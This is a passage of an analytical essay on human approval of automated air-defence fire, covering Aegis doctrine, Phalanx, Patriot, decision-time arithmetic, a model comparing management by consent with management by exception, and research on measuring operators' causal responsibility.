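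The drawback is that a rule can leave out relevant information. Calfee's simulated watch team classifies an aircraft from seven cues, including its radar emissions, where it came from, and how it answers a radio warning. None of these three appears in the list of conditions that Montgomery takes from Gersh. A crew could partly make up for this, for instance by excluding a corridor that leads from a civilian airport. But a pilot's convincing answer to the ship's warning will not stop an automatic launch unless a person hears it and acts.

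The risk of approving fire in advance depends on how many innocent aircraft could meet the conditions. Hardly anything harmless flies at twice the speed of sound a few metres above the sea, straight at a warship, so a captain gives up little by not reviewing each such track. A rule that covers any unidentified track above 500 knots is riskier, because military jets fly that fast and an airliner with a strong tailwind can too. Advance approval therefore relies on threats flying differently from ordinary traffic, and that difference can shrink after the captain has approved the rule, such as when a carrier's aircraft return by an unexpected route.

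A captain also approves a rate of error, usually without seeing it expressed that way. The Ship Self-Defense System gives each track a quality score that reflects how sure the computer is that the track is real:

track quality = log₁₀(average hours between false tracks of this kind)

If such tracks are false once in 24 hours, the score is 1.38. Each extra point means false tracks are ten times rarer. The designers would accept a false recommendation to the operator once in x hours, where x is classified, but a false automatic missile launch only once in 100x hours. A track therefore needs two more points of quality for the computer to launch a missile automatically than for it to recommend a launch.

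That hundredfold margin roughly measures how much safety the designers expected an operator's approval to add. But for "quick-reaction" automatic engagements, they accepted the same error rate as for recommendations. Officers can also choose a "sensitive" response instead of a "normal" one, which lets the system fire on a less certain track. All these rates concern tracks with no real object behind them, so they don't cover the risk of firing on a friendly jet, which can have an excellent track quality score.

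Doctrine statements also interact. Besides weapons doctrine, Calfee describes statements that send IFF challenges automatically, statements that identify tracks such as airliners from their speed, course and altitude, and statements that remove suspected clutter from the displays. The identity condition in a weapons statement may depend on a label that another statement assigned. If that label is wrong, the system will apply the captain's conditions correctly to a misidentified track. Montgomery found that Aegis operators distrusted the automatic setting partly because they did not fully understand how the statements combined. This seriously weakens the idea of advance approval, because a captain who can't predict what a set of rules will do has not really decided what to approve.

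The Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Rules of engagement policies automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* proposes extending this approach to the rules of engagement themselves. The computer would check and enforce all of them, since missile defence leaves people time only for overrides. Speed conditions are easy to encode, but a standing order that depends on "hostile intent" is much harder, because somebody would have to decide beforehand which radar measurements amount to intent.

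Galluch has said that the aim in Aegis is always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon". In Auto-Special with the key at green, people make that decision about a class of targets rather than about each track. The crew still matters because it can notice a mistake and turn the key. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, stresses this point in Army AL&T's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, where he rejects the argument that Aegis means the military already has fully autonomous weapons. He says the equivalent of a fully autonomous weapon would be to set a ship to Auto-Special, point it at enemy territory and have everyone get off.

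### The Phalanx gun

Advance approval is most extensive with Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. The U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021) states that the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. According to FAS, the gun can do this without help from the ship's other systems, although the crew can override it.

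Phalanx can operate in either engagement mode. In manual mode, the gun recommends firing and an operator fires it. In automatic mode, the gun's own program picks the target and fires. On a ship where no wider system governs the gun, the crew's approval amounts to little more than switching it to automatic, so the captain approves a class of targets defined mostly by the people who wrote the program. With the Ship Self-Defense System, the captain regains some of that choice because a doctrine statement can also set conditions for the gun. In the published sample, the 500-knot condition is the same for Phalanx as for the missile, but Phalanx does not require an invalid IFF response. The sample gives the Phalanx response as "sensitive".

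There are good reasons to accept such a broad approval here. Calfee's simulation gives the gun a range of one nautical mile, compared with eighty for the ship's missiles, so the gun endangers far fewer passing aircraft. An incoming missile that close will hit within seconds, so consent would usually come too late. Prengaman and colleagues hold that a false action is less acceptable the more damage it can do, and they tolerate a false automatic Phalanx engagement ten times as often as a false automatic missile launch.

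The gun can still endanger friendly aircraft despite its short range. National Security Journal reports that Phalanx destroyed a Houthi missile in the Red Sea after it came within a mile of a destroyer, and that in an earlier incident a Phalanx opened fire on a friendly US jet. Two incidents are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that an aircraft can come close enough to a ship to fall within a class of targets that its crew approved with missiles in mind.

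### Aegis compared with Patriot

Comparisons of Aegis and Patriot usually favour the Navy's Aegis. Its crews write their own rules, so the automation reflects what the captain wants, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 relied on logic that engineers had written years earlier. The captain who activates Aegis doctrine has perhaps eighteen years' experience, while a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh from training made the decision in the first fatal Patriot shootdown. Hawley adds that Aegis crews use their system daily at sea and get honest feedback, while Patriot crews train in a "sham environment" and mostly watch their screens when deployed.

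Aegis and Patriot differ greatly in who writes the rules, but only in degree. Patriot units also gave a form of advance approval when they entered corridors, speed limits and override time before a fight, but their crews couldn't write a new rule for one kind of threat.

Montgomery's more fundamental objection is that the two services were doing different jobs. In 2003 Patriot batteries were at war, defending fixed places against a known, limited type of threat, and commanders thought the risk of further accidents was low. An Aegis ship faces many kinds of threat from every direction, often in peacetime, when one mistaken launch could start a conflict. On this view, the Navy kept people in the firing decision because of its mission and its tradition of holding the captain responsible for everything, not necessarily because it had found a better way to automate weapons.

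Montgomery also doubts that the Navy's caution is safe. The paper opens with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea that has its key off and needs an operator's permission to fire. Supersonic missiles sink it before the crew can respond. A fictional scenario can't show how often this would happen, but it does show that keeping doctrine ready and inactive works only if the captain anticipates the fight.

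The safety records of Patriot and Aegis are also hard to compare. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days of the 2003 war, so friendly aircraft were constantly near Patriot batteries operating in automatic mode. Aegis ships have spent most of their time with no weapons doctrine active, so a lack of accidents in Auto-Special would be little evidence of its safety. The Navy's preference for human approval has not prevented disasters either. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 on its captain's order, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024.

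## How much time the threat leaves for a human decision

Hawley would accept automatic fire against many ballistic missiles at once, and Galluch would reserve Auto-Special for raids too dense for a dozen people to handle. Both believe that at some point people can no longer approve each shot in time. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of that point.

Suppose a ship's radar detects an approaching missile. The crew wants to destroy it before it comes within a certain distance, because debris from a closer hit could still strike the ship. The computer needs part of the missile's flight time between those two points to build a track and classify it, and the interceptor needs another part to fly out. What remains is the decision window, W:

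W = (detection range − nearest acceptable intercept range) / threat speed − system processing time − interceptor flight time

Everything a person does has to fit into W, including noticing the track, checking it, talking to colleagues and pressing the switch. If W is zero or negative, no operator can approve the shot in time.

Against a missile flying low over the sea, the Earth's curvature usually limits the detection range. Radar waves travel almost straight, so the missile stays below the horizon until it is fairly close, however powerful the radar is. It appears at a distance of about

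d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. Without an atmosphere the constant would be about 3.57. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so a radar can see a little past the geometric horizon.

In an illustrative case, with assumed figures rather than data on a real ship, a radar mounted 20 metres up first detects a missile flying 5 metres above the water at about 27.6 km. The crew wants to intercept it no closer than 5 km, processing takes 10 seconds and the interceptor flies for 6 seconds. A missile at 290 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 22.6 km in 78 seconds, which leaves about 62 seconds for a human decision. A missile at 900 metres per second covers it in 25 seconds, which leaves about 9.

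The second missile is three times as fast but leaves only about a seventh of the time for a human decision, because processing and interceptor flight take 16 seconds in both cases. A missile travelling at about 1,400 metres per second, roughly four times the speed of sound, would leave no time to decide.

If four missiles arrive together and each needs 8 seconds of one operator's attention, checking all four takes 32 seconds. Against the slow missiles, the operator finishes with half a minute to spare. Against the fast ones, the operator can approve one shot, but about a second later it is too late for the other three.

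### What lengthens or shortens the window

The table changes one assumption at a time. "Approvals" is how many missiles one operator could check, at 8 seconds each, if they all arrived together.

| Change to the example | Window at 290 m/s | Approvals | Window at 900 m/s | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 s | 7 | 9 s | 1 |
| Processing takes 5 s, not 10 s | 67 s | 8 | 14 s | 1 |
| Radar stands at 40 m, not 20 m | 88 s | 11 | 18 s | 2 |
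| Radar detects the missile 5 km later | 45 s | 5 | 4 s | 0 |
| Crew spends 30 s asking headquarters | 32 s | 4 | None | 0 |

Late detection cuts the crew's window against the fast missile by more than half. Jamming, rough seas or a small target could all cause it. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres would see the same missile at about 235 km, and a ship that received this track immediately would have about four minutes to judge even the fast missile. Sharing tracks between sensors can therefore save far more time than hurrying the operator, provided the network is quick. In *One minute to impact* (Harding, 2026), Tom Withington of the think tank RUSI likewise says that an interceptor is of limited value if information does not reach its operators soon enough.

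The last row quantifies Hawley's complaint about the Air Force's control of Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns. A 30-second request leaves just enough time to approve four slow missiles, if one request covers all of them. Against the fast missile, even a certain approval from headquarters comes too late. The usual remedy is to delegate authority to the crew beforehand, so that a human still approves the engagement but without the wider view that headquarters may have.

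### A simulation with 17 decisions

Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) applied similar arithmetic to a whole engagement in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a master's project at the US Naval Postgraduate School. They split the engagement into 17 decisions, from accepting a first detection to authorising a second attack. They then simulated a single threat against different levels of automation, running each case 1,000 times. Each decision's duration varied at random by up to 10 percent, and the defence succeeded if it finished before the threat arrived.

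| Time until the threat arrives | Who decides | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 58.65 minutes | People only | 100% |
| 9.72 minutes | People and computer, divided according to risk | 0% |
| 9.72 minutes | The same, with six decisions more automated | 100% |
| 1.51 minutes | Computer only | 83.5% |

The middle two rows are the most relevant to the engagement mode. The team first assigned automation according to how much harm an error at each step could do, so people kept the riskiest decisions, such as choosing how to attack and checking whether friendly forces were too close. In every run, the missile hit while the defenders were still choosing how to attack. The team then raised the level of automation for those two decisions and four others, and the defence succeeded every time. On these numbers, assigning tasks by potential harm makes the defence too slow to stop a threat almost ten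 minutes away.

But Jones and colleagues did not measure how long people or computers take to decide. They divided 58.65 minutes by 17 to give a person about 3.45 minutes per decision, and divided 1.51 minutes by 17 to give the computer about five seconds. They took the times for intermediate levels of automation from a curve between the two. The results therefore follow largely from these inputs. If a person needed ten seconds per decision, all 17 would take under three minutes, and people could finish within the threat's 9.72 minutes without any automation. Jones and colleagues recommended collecting real decision times to refine the model.

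Most of the difference in time between the longest and shortest scenarios comes from detection range. In the longest, the threat was a Chinese WZ-8 drone, which the team assumed would fly at about four times the speed of sound. The defenders had almost an hour because the team also assumed they had an early-warning radar with a range of 4,828 km. In the shortest, an Aegis ship with a 310 km radar faced a hypersonic missile. The missile was 2.5 times as fast as the drone and the radar's range was almost 16 times shorter, which made the window 39 times shorter.

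The hour is also unrealistic. By the horizon formula, a radar on the ground could not detect an aircraft at an altitude of 30 km, about three times an airliner's, until it was about 710 km away. At the drone's assumed speed, it would then arrive in less than nine minutes. A human team would have time to complete two of the 17 decisions at 3.45 minutes each.

The shortest scenario also overstates the time available, because its 1.51 minutes run until impact and the model allows only about six seconds for everything outside the 17 decisions. If the ship has to intercept the missile at least 20 km away, the 90 seconds fall to about 68 at the project's own speeds for the missile and the Navy's SM-2 interceptor, even before subtracting the computer's processing time. The simulation helps identify where an engagement can lose time, but it is weak evidence for how much automation any particular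 threat requires.

### Reaction times in the Red Sea

Better evidence on how quickly people decide comes from US destroyers that defended shipping against the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia in Yemen, from October 2023. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, a record of a *60 Minutes* broadcast, Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason describes seeing anti-ship ballistic missiles one to two minutes away, which left him 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who had commanded the Navy's forces in the region, gives the same decision time and puts the missiles' speed at about Mach 5.

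Commander Jeremy Robertson of USS Carney gave a similar figure of "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish after his ship came home, according to Stancy in *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. In that time, Task & Purpose reports, the crew had to check whether the missile was inbound and whether the ship could reach it, and then make sure that no sailor was on deck, where the launch could hurt them.

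The two captains may have been timing different things. Smith describes his own share of the decision, while Robertson seems to include the crew's whole response. Both gave journalists rough ranges from memory. Still, their figures agree well and fit the formula, in which processing and interceptor flight take up most of a missile's one or two minutes.

These accounts also suggest that nine seconds can be enough for a person to decide. Carney had 51 engagements in six months, and both captains describe people making the decisions, although neither specifies the ship's Aegis settings. This is evidence against using management by exception for every fast missile. JAPCC allows it only when almost no time remains. It doesn't give a number, but the captains' accounts suggest that the threshold for a single missile could be below ten seconds.

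However, these conditions favoured a quick decision. The crews were expecting attacks from a known coast, and almost nothing harmless moves like a ballistic missile at Mach 5. Deciding whether a track is a cruise missile or a friendly jet is harder and may take a crew longer.

The crews also rarely had to make several such decisions at once. Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* reported in early 2024 that most intercepts involved one or two targets at a time, and quoted a warning that nobody yet knew how crews would handle coordinated salvos. Even in Carney's first battle, on 19 October 2023, the ship shot down 15 drones and four missiles over ten hours, or about one every half hour on average, according to 19FortyFive's *A U.S. Navy Guided Missile Destroyer Battled Houthi Missiles and Drones*.

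The Houthi missile that a Phalanx gun destroyed within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely left far less time. US officials told CNN that destroyers had previously intercepted such cruise missiles at eight miles or more (*US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). At the 290 metres per second assumed earlier, a missile takes 45 to 50 seconds to cover eight miles and about six seconds to cover one.

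### Missiles and drones in the 2026 Iran war

Kuwait City is less than 90 km from Iran. Harding quotes the military analyst Francis Tusa, who estimates that Kuwait's defenders may have as little as 45 seconds to respond to some attacks. That covers the whole response, including processing and interceptor flight. If those took 16 seconds, as in the ship example, people would have 29 seconds left, and a request to a distant headquarters could use all of it.

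A drone would take about half an hour to cover the same 90 km, which gives far more warning. This assumes the speed Jones and colleagues give for the Iranian Shahed-129, 2.92 km a minute, or about 49 metres per second. In the ship example, a drone at that speed leaves a window of about seven and a half minutes, long enough for one operator to approve 56 shots at 8 seconds each. Speed alone is therefore no reason to remove human approval of shots at drones.

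Large numbers of drones make it harder for an operator to approve each shot in time, and late detection makes this worse. If the radar first detects the drones at 10 km instead of 27.6 km, the window falls to about 87 seconds and the operator can approve only ten shots. Harding's account of an attack on Kuwait in early June 2026 fits this pattern. Iran launched 30 drones and missiles, and at least one drone got through and hit the international airport, killing one person and injuring 63. Thirty approvals at 8 seconds each would take four minutes, which fits easily within seven and a half minutes' warning but not within 87 seconds.

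That does not show that slow approvals let the drone through. Jeremy Binnie of the defence publisher Janes blamed gaps in short-range defences, and said that the more weapons an attacker uses, the more are likely to "leak" through. Low-flying drones can also approach from unexpected directions, where nobody has placed a suitable weapon, and faster approval would not fix either problem.

The first day of the war is similarly ambiguous. The United Arab Emirates detected 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones on 28 February, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026). Its defence ministry said it intercepted all the missiles except five that fell into the sea, and all but 14 of the drones. On these figures, the defenders stopped every ballistic missile that threatened land but missed some of the much slower drones. Spread evenly over 24 hours, the 346 objects would arrive about once every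 four minutes across the entire country, and a few crews could easily approve each interception individually. But saturation depends on how many arrive together at one battery, which national totals do not show.

Drones now make up most of the targets in Kuwait's count. Gulf News' *Military says no casualties reported after overnight swarm of hostile UAVs* (2026) gives the count by 11 June as 893 drones, 379 ballistic missiles and 15 cruise missiles. A crew that had to approve every shot would have given most of its approvals for drones, each of which, taken alone, left plenty of time to decide.

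Attackers can exploit this by mixing slow and fast weapons. RUSI describes Iran combining drones with missiles or rockets, partly to overwhelm air defences. Turse (2026), in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*, reports that mixed attacks continued in July as the United States ran short of interceptors. Suppose an operator is checking a drone when the fast missile from the ship example appears. The operator has about 9 seconds for the missile and needs 8, so must stop checking the drone within about one second. An operator who finishes checking the drone first would lose the chance to shoot at the missile, even though the drone could easily have waited.

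A list ordered by urgency, like Patriot's, helps only if the operator switches to the most urgent target at once. A second operator helps more, as does a separate setting for ballistic missiles like the one Patriot apparently had in 2003. Scarce interceptors make the shortage of time worse. If the crew has to decide whether a cheap drone is worth an expensive missile, each approval will probably take longer than 8 seconds.

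The engagement mode does not change how many tracks a person can check before time runs out. An operator with a veto also needs 8 seconds to examine each track and, as with Patriot, may have less time overall.

### Decisions that felt more urgent than they were

The formula applies only if the track is a threat. A crew loses nothing by waiting when the aircraft is friendly, but if it mistakes that aircraft for a missile, it will work to the missile's deadline. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made this mistake and had about a minute to decide.

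On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s within about a minute, shooting down one and narrowly missing the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that those aboard the ship had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an anti-ship cruise missile. The Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials said the same of three other mishaps on that deployment, despite the pressure of combat.

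Much of what went wrong had begun hours or weeks earlier. The strike group's IFF equipment had been faulty for weeks, and its main data link had failed for about three hours that evening. People aboard Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. Somebody could have counted the returning aircraft without the time pressure of a missile threat, and that would probably have helped more than a few extra seconds to decide.

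Waiting may still have been unsafe once the crew believed the label. The Houthis had been firing real cruise missiles, and a captain who demands certainty about each one may lose the ship. Firing before the window closes also leaves time for a second shot if the first misses. If the crew in the ship example wants the first intercept at 10 km, and the interceptor needs 12 seconds to get there, the window against the slow missile falls from 62 seconds to 39, and there is no window against the fast missile.

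The slow missile still leaves 39 seconds, and a crew that fires after ten gives up 29 seconds in which a voice call or a second IFF challenge might reveal a friend. Time was not the only constraint aboard the strike group's ships. According to Marine Corps Times, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, although someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

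## What each mode does when the operator stays silent

The two modes differ only in their default, so the choice between them matters more as operators more often fail to answer before the decision window closes. A small unpublished model, built for this comparison with invented inputs, can show how much more.

Take a track that the computer wants to shoot at. Three probabilities describe the operator:

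- p is the chance that the operator decides in time.
- d is the chance that an operator who decides in time catches a wrong target.
- f is the chance that an operator who decides in time wrongly rejects a real threat.

Under management by consent, the weapon fires only if the operator decides in time and approves. The chance of that is p(1 − d) for a wrong target and p(1 − f) for a real threat. Under management by exception, the weapon fires unless the operator decides in time and rejects the shot, so the chances are 1 − pd and 1 − pf. Subtracting one mode from the other gives the same gap for both kinds of target:

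(1 − pd) − p(1 − d) = 1 − p

(1 − pf) − p(1 − f) = 1 − p

Management by exception therefore fires more often on both friends and enemies, and the difference equals the chance that the operator does not decide in time. The table assumes an operator who catches three in ten of the computer's mistakes (d = 0.3) and rarely rejects a real threat (f = 0.02).

| Chance of deciding in time | Target | Chance of firing, consent | Chance of firing, exception | Gap |
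|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Wrong | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | Real | 0.882 | 0.982 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | Real | 0.392 | 0.992 | 0.6 |

When the operator nearly always decides in time, the mode matters less than the operator's judgement. Doubling d to 0.6 would cut the chance of firing on a wrong target by 27 percentage points in either mode, while switching from exception to consent would cut it by only 10. When the operator decides in time only 40 percent of the time, the mode matters more, because switching would cut the chance by 60 points and doubling d would cut it by 12.

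Under consent, wrongful engagements fall from 0.63 to 0.28 as the operator gets slower. A unit that counted only wrongful engagements would seem to be getting safer while it was losing the ability to defend anything.

### When management by exception does less harm

Let r be the share of flagged tracks that are real threats, M the cost of a missed engagement and W the cost of a wrongful one. For each flagged track, switching from consent to exception prevents a miss with probability r(1 − p) and adds a wrongful engagement with probability (1 − r)(1 − p). Exception is better when

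r(1 − p)M > (1 − r)(1 − p)W

As long as the operator sometimes fails to decide in time, 1 − p is above zero and cancels:

rM > (1 − r)W

Management by exception is better than management by consent when the share of flagged tracks that are real threats, times the harm from failing to engage a threat, exceeds the share that are not, times the harm from a wrongful engagement. The operator's speed and accuracy don't affect this comparison.

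If 950 of 1,000 flagged tracks are real threats and p is 0.9, switching from consent to exception prevents 95 misses and adds 5 wrongful engagements. If p is 0.4, it prevents 570 misses and adds 30 wrongful engagements. The ratio is 19 to 1 in both cases, so exception is better unless a wrongful engagement is more than 19 times as bad as a miss. When the operator has less time, the choice of mode affects more tracks, but the better mode stays the same.

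This is at odds with the usual argument that short warning times justify automatic fire. In the model, a short warning time is not enough. If most flagged tracks were friendly, automatic fire would do more harm the more often operators stayed silent. The usual argument may still reach the right answer for ballistic missiles, which leave little time, but the reason to favour management by exception there is that almost nothing harmless looks like a ballistic missile.

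Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a similar rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They compare the expected value of each option, using its rates of misses and false alarms, the benefits and harms, and how common failures are. In the silence model, the person's error rates cancel because the same person works in both modes. The choice therefore depends only on whether the computer would do more good than harm by firing on every flagged track with nobody watching. An attentive operator can improve on either default, but the operator's presence is no reason to prefer automatic fire.

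The share r depends on the traffic as well as the software. Suppose a computer flags 95 percent of threats and 1 percent of harmless tracks. If half of all tracks are threats, about 99 percent of flagged tracks are threats. If one track in a thousand is a threat, only about 9 percent are. When wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally harmful, management by exception is the right mode in the first case and badly wrong in the second.

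Hawley's figures for Patriot in 2003 give a rough idea of r in one war. Nine of the eleven engagements were against real missiles, so consent would have been better only if a wrongful engagement was more than 4.5 times as bad as a miss. That calculation combines targets with different labels. If all nine missiles were labelled ballistic missiles, as the F/A-18 was, the computer was right about nine of the ten targets with that label and wrong about the only one it labelled an anti-radiation missile, the Tornado. These samples are far too small to estimate r and leave out flagged tracks at which nobody fired, but they suggest estimating r separately for each kind of threat. Separate estimates are easier to act on with Aegis doctrine statements than with a single switch.

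The figure can also go out of date quickly. After Iraq's missile fire declined, almost any track that Patriot flagged as a ballistic missile to intercept would have been misclassified, though commanders could not have known that at the time.

The harms are harder to agree on than the shares. M should be the harm a miss adds after other defences have tried to stop the threat, so a working Phalanx reduces the average harm to a ship that doesn't fire its longer-range missiles. W includes the people killed and, for a ship in peacetime, the risk of starting a war.

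### Where the assumptions can fail

The model's most doubtful assumption is that p, d and f are the same in both modes. In the earlier Patriot example, the crew had 35 seconds to approve a shot but only ten to veto it. If those times gave p = 0.9 for approving and p = 0.4 for vetoing, the system would fire on 63 percent of wrong targets under consent and 88 percent under exception. For real threats, the figures would be 88.2 and 99.2 percent. Exception would therefore raise the firing rate by 25 percentage points on wrong targets and 11 points on real threats. If a wrongful engagement and a miss were equally bad, exception would be the better mode only when r was above 69 percent, instead of 50.

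Operators' accuracy could also differ between the modes. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people contributed less to the outcome when they supervised an automated decision than when the automation advised them. If that means vetoing operators catch fewer mistakes, it counts against exception. Operators who approve shots out of habit would count against consent. If operators review 90 percent of wrong targets in time in both modes (p = 0.9), but recognize only 10 percent of those as wrong under consent (d = 0.1) and 30 percent under exception (d = 0.3), the system would fire on 81 percent of wrong targets under consent and 73 percent under exception.

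In the model, silence is also independent of whether the track is a real threat. Since the modes differ only when the operator stays silent, r should be the share of real threats among the unanswered tracks, which may be far from the overall share. If crews hesitate over ambiguous tracks, a disproportionate number of the unanswered tracks will be friends, which favours consent. Crews that fall silent because twenty missiles have arrived at once will leave mostly threats unanswered, which favours exception. For example, if half the flagged tracks are real threats and operators answer in time for 90 percent of the non-threats but only 40 percent of the threats, then 86 percent of the unanswered tracks are threats.

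The model also treats each track separately, although p would fall as the queue grows in a raid. It does not account for aborting an interceptor in flight.

### How much of the outcome comes from the operator

Governments often answer worries about automated weapons by promising to keep a human involved. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure how much difference that involvement makes. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties a person is assigned, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on the outcome. An operator can have extensive role responsibility but very little causal responsibility.

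Their example is a weapon that detects and classifies objects, each of which is either a target or "noise" (something that resembles a target but should not be engaged). The operator and the computer observe different properties of the object, and neither observation is conclusive. The model needs four inputs:

- the share of objects that are targets
- the operator's sensitivity, meaning how well the operator can tell targets from noise
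- the computer's sensitivity
- the relative costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions.

Douer and Meyer work out how a perfectly rational operator would combine the computer's label with their own observation. Such an operator needs less evidence to engage when the computer labels something a target and more when it labels it noise. The better the computer is, the further apart these two thresholds are.

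They then measure the operator's contribution with entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Here X is the operator's choice to engage or abort. Entropy is 0 if the operator always makes the same choice and 1 bit if the two choices are equally likely. If Y is the computer's label, H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the operator's choice that remains once the label is known, and

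responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

A result of 0 means the label fully predicts the operator's choice, so the outcomes would be the same without an operator. A result of 1 means the label has no bearing on the operator's choice.

Suppose the operator from the silence model always decides in time, the computer flags one track in five, 90 percent of the flagged tracks are real threats, and the weapon never fires on unflagged tracks. The operator then lets 95.2 percent of the proposed shots go ahead. H(X|Y) is 0.056 bits and H(X) is 0.702 bits, so the formula puts the operator's responsibility at about 8 percent, even though this operator stops three in ten of the wrongful engagements. The score is low because the operator rarely departs from the computer's label, and entropy doesn't account for how many lives depend on those departures.

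Douer and Meyer assume in their main numerical results that one object in five is a target and that the operator and the weapon's designers weigh errors the same way.

| Computer's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's responsibility |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Under 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

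These shares are for an ideal operator, who defers to a better computer because doing so is rational. Disagreement about values can raise the operator's share. With a computer three times as sensitive as the operator, the share rises from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent if the operator's and computer's thresholds for engaging differ more than tenfold. An operator who dreads killing a friendly pilot far more than the designers did has good reason to discount the computer's label, even if the computer is better at identifying the object.

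Douer and Meyer apply one formula to both engagement modes. The only difference they see between the modes is whether the operator must act to carry out a decision or can remain passive. Both modes therefore get the same score, and Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference is "not always as substantial as commonly perceived".

That conclusion depends on an operator who always decides, which corresponds to p = 1 in the silence model, where both modes also give identical results. Douer and Meyer describe their model as a first step that ignores temporal aspects, and they leave the time a decision takes to future work. The omission might be harmless for most office software, but for air defence it excludes the operator's silence, the only circumstance in which the mode makes a difference.

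If the operator in the worked example decides in time in only 40 percent of cases, the formula gives about 4 percent responsibility under exception and 49 percent under consent. The consent score has risen sixfold because the operator answers less often. The formula counts every departure from the computer's label as a human contribution, even when it happens because the operator didn't respond. By the same logic, an operator who ignored the label and tossed a coin would score 100 percent. A high score is therefore poor evidence of human control unless somebody also checks how often the operator made a decision.

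*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) replaces entropy with structural causal models, which set out explicitly what causes what. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) model decisions in which the situation changes over time. They found that fatigue could greatly alter the operator's share of responsibility, an effect they call a "Responsibility Cliff".

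Real people also defer less than the ideal operator would. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students sort rectangles into long and short with help from a computer's red or green signal. The results were fairly close to the model's predictions for three of the four combinations of human and computer ability. But when people with poor information worked with an accurate computer, they took on 46 percent of the responsibility instead of the predicted 12 percent. They would have scored better by obeying the signal, so a larger human contribution can mean more mistakes. The experiment offers little evidence about silence, because the rectangle stayed on screen for 30 seconds and participants had to click to give either answer.

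### Who caused a particular error

Averages do not show who caused a particular shootdown. In the silence model, an operator approved every wrongful engagement that occurs under consent. Under exception, the share of wrongful engagements that occur without an operator's decision is (1 − p)/(1 − pd). With d = 0.3, that share is 14 percent at p = 0.9 and 68 percent at p = 0.4. Under consent, undecided cases can only become missed engagements. The operator never decided in 85 percent of missed engagements at p = 0.9 and in 99 percent at p = 0.4.

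In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) put the human's comparative contribution to a single event at zero if the system alone decided and acted, as when a car brakes by itself. A launch that nobody had time to veto fits that description. But the zero covers only the operator's part in that one decision, not the earlier decisions to put the weapon in automatic mode and, perhaps, to give the operator a second job to do at the same time.

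An operator's silence is harder to classify under management by consent. Suppose the computer recommends a shot, the operator doesn't respond, and the incoming missile gets through. The system held fire by default, without anyone deciding against the shot, so much of the responsibility lies with whoever chose the mode and staffed the console.

When the person did make a choice, Douer and Meyer measure how much of the information behind it was the person's own and how reasonable the choice was given everything the person knew. In their example, the computer's label alone implies a 72 percent chance that an object is real. The person's own observation implies 1 percent, and the two together imply 8 percent. The person rejects the object, which turns out to be real. On their measures, the person supplied 79 percent of the information and acted entirely reasonably, because rejecting such objects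 is the correct policy even though it will be wrong 8 percent of the time. A shootdown inquiry could use the same reasoning to avoid judging an operator by the result alone. It would need more than a log of switch presses to establish what the operator had noticed and how reliable that was.

People on the scene may be less forgiving. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied an Israeli cheese factory where an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for washing. The alert is right 99.975 percent of the time. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the tank is empty in about 99.8 percent of cases. Washing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average and a needless check costs 750, so the best policy is always to obey, which makes the operator's causal responsibility zero. Five employees judged a case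 in which obeying had ruined a tank of milk. One, the control-room operator, thought the worker had acted mostly correctly. The other four, including the finance chief, put most or all of the responsibility on the worker. The evidence is weak because the sample is so small and comes from one factory, but an operator who approves a shot on a reliable computer's advice could easily meet the same reaction.

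The cheese worker's excuse does not fully apply to weapons. By the factory's figures, checking a doubtful alert would be worthwhile only if washing a full tank were about 440 times as bad as making a needless check. Shooting down an airliner could well be more than 440 times as bad as a few seconds' delay, so a doubtful weapon operator with time left should usually check.

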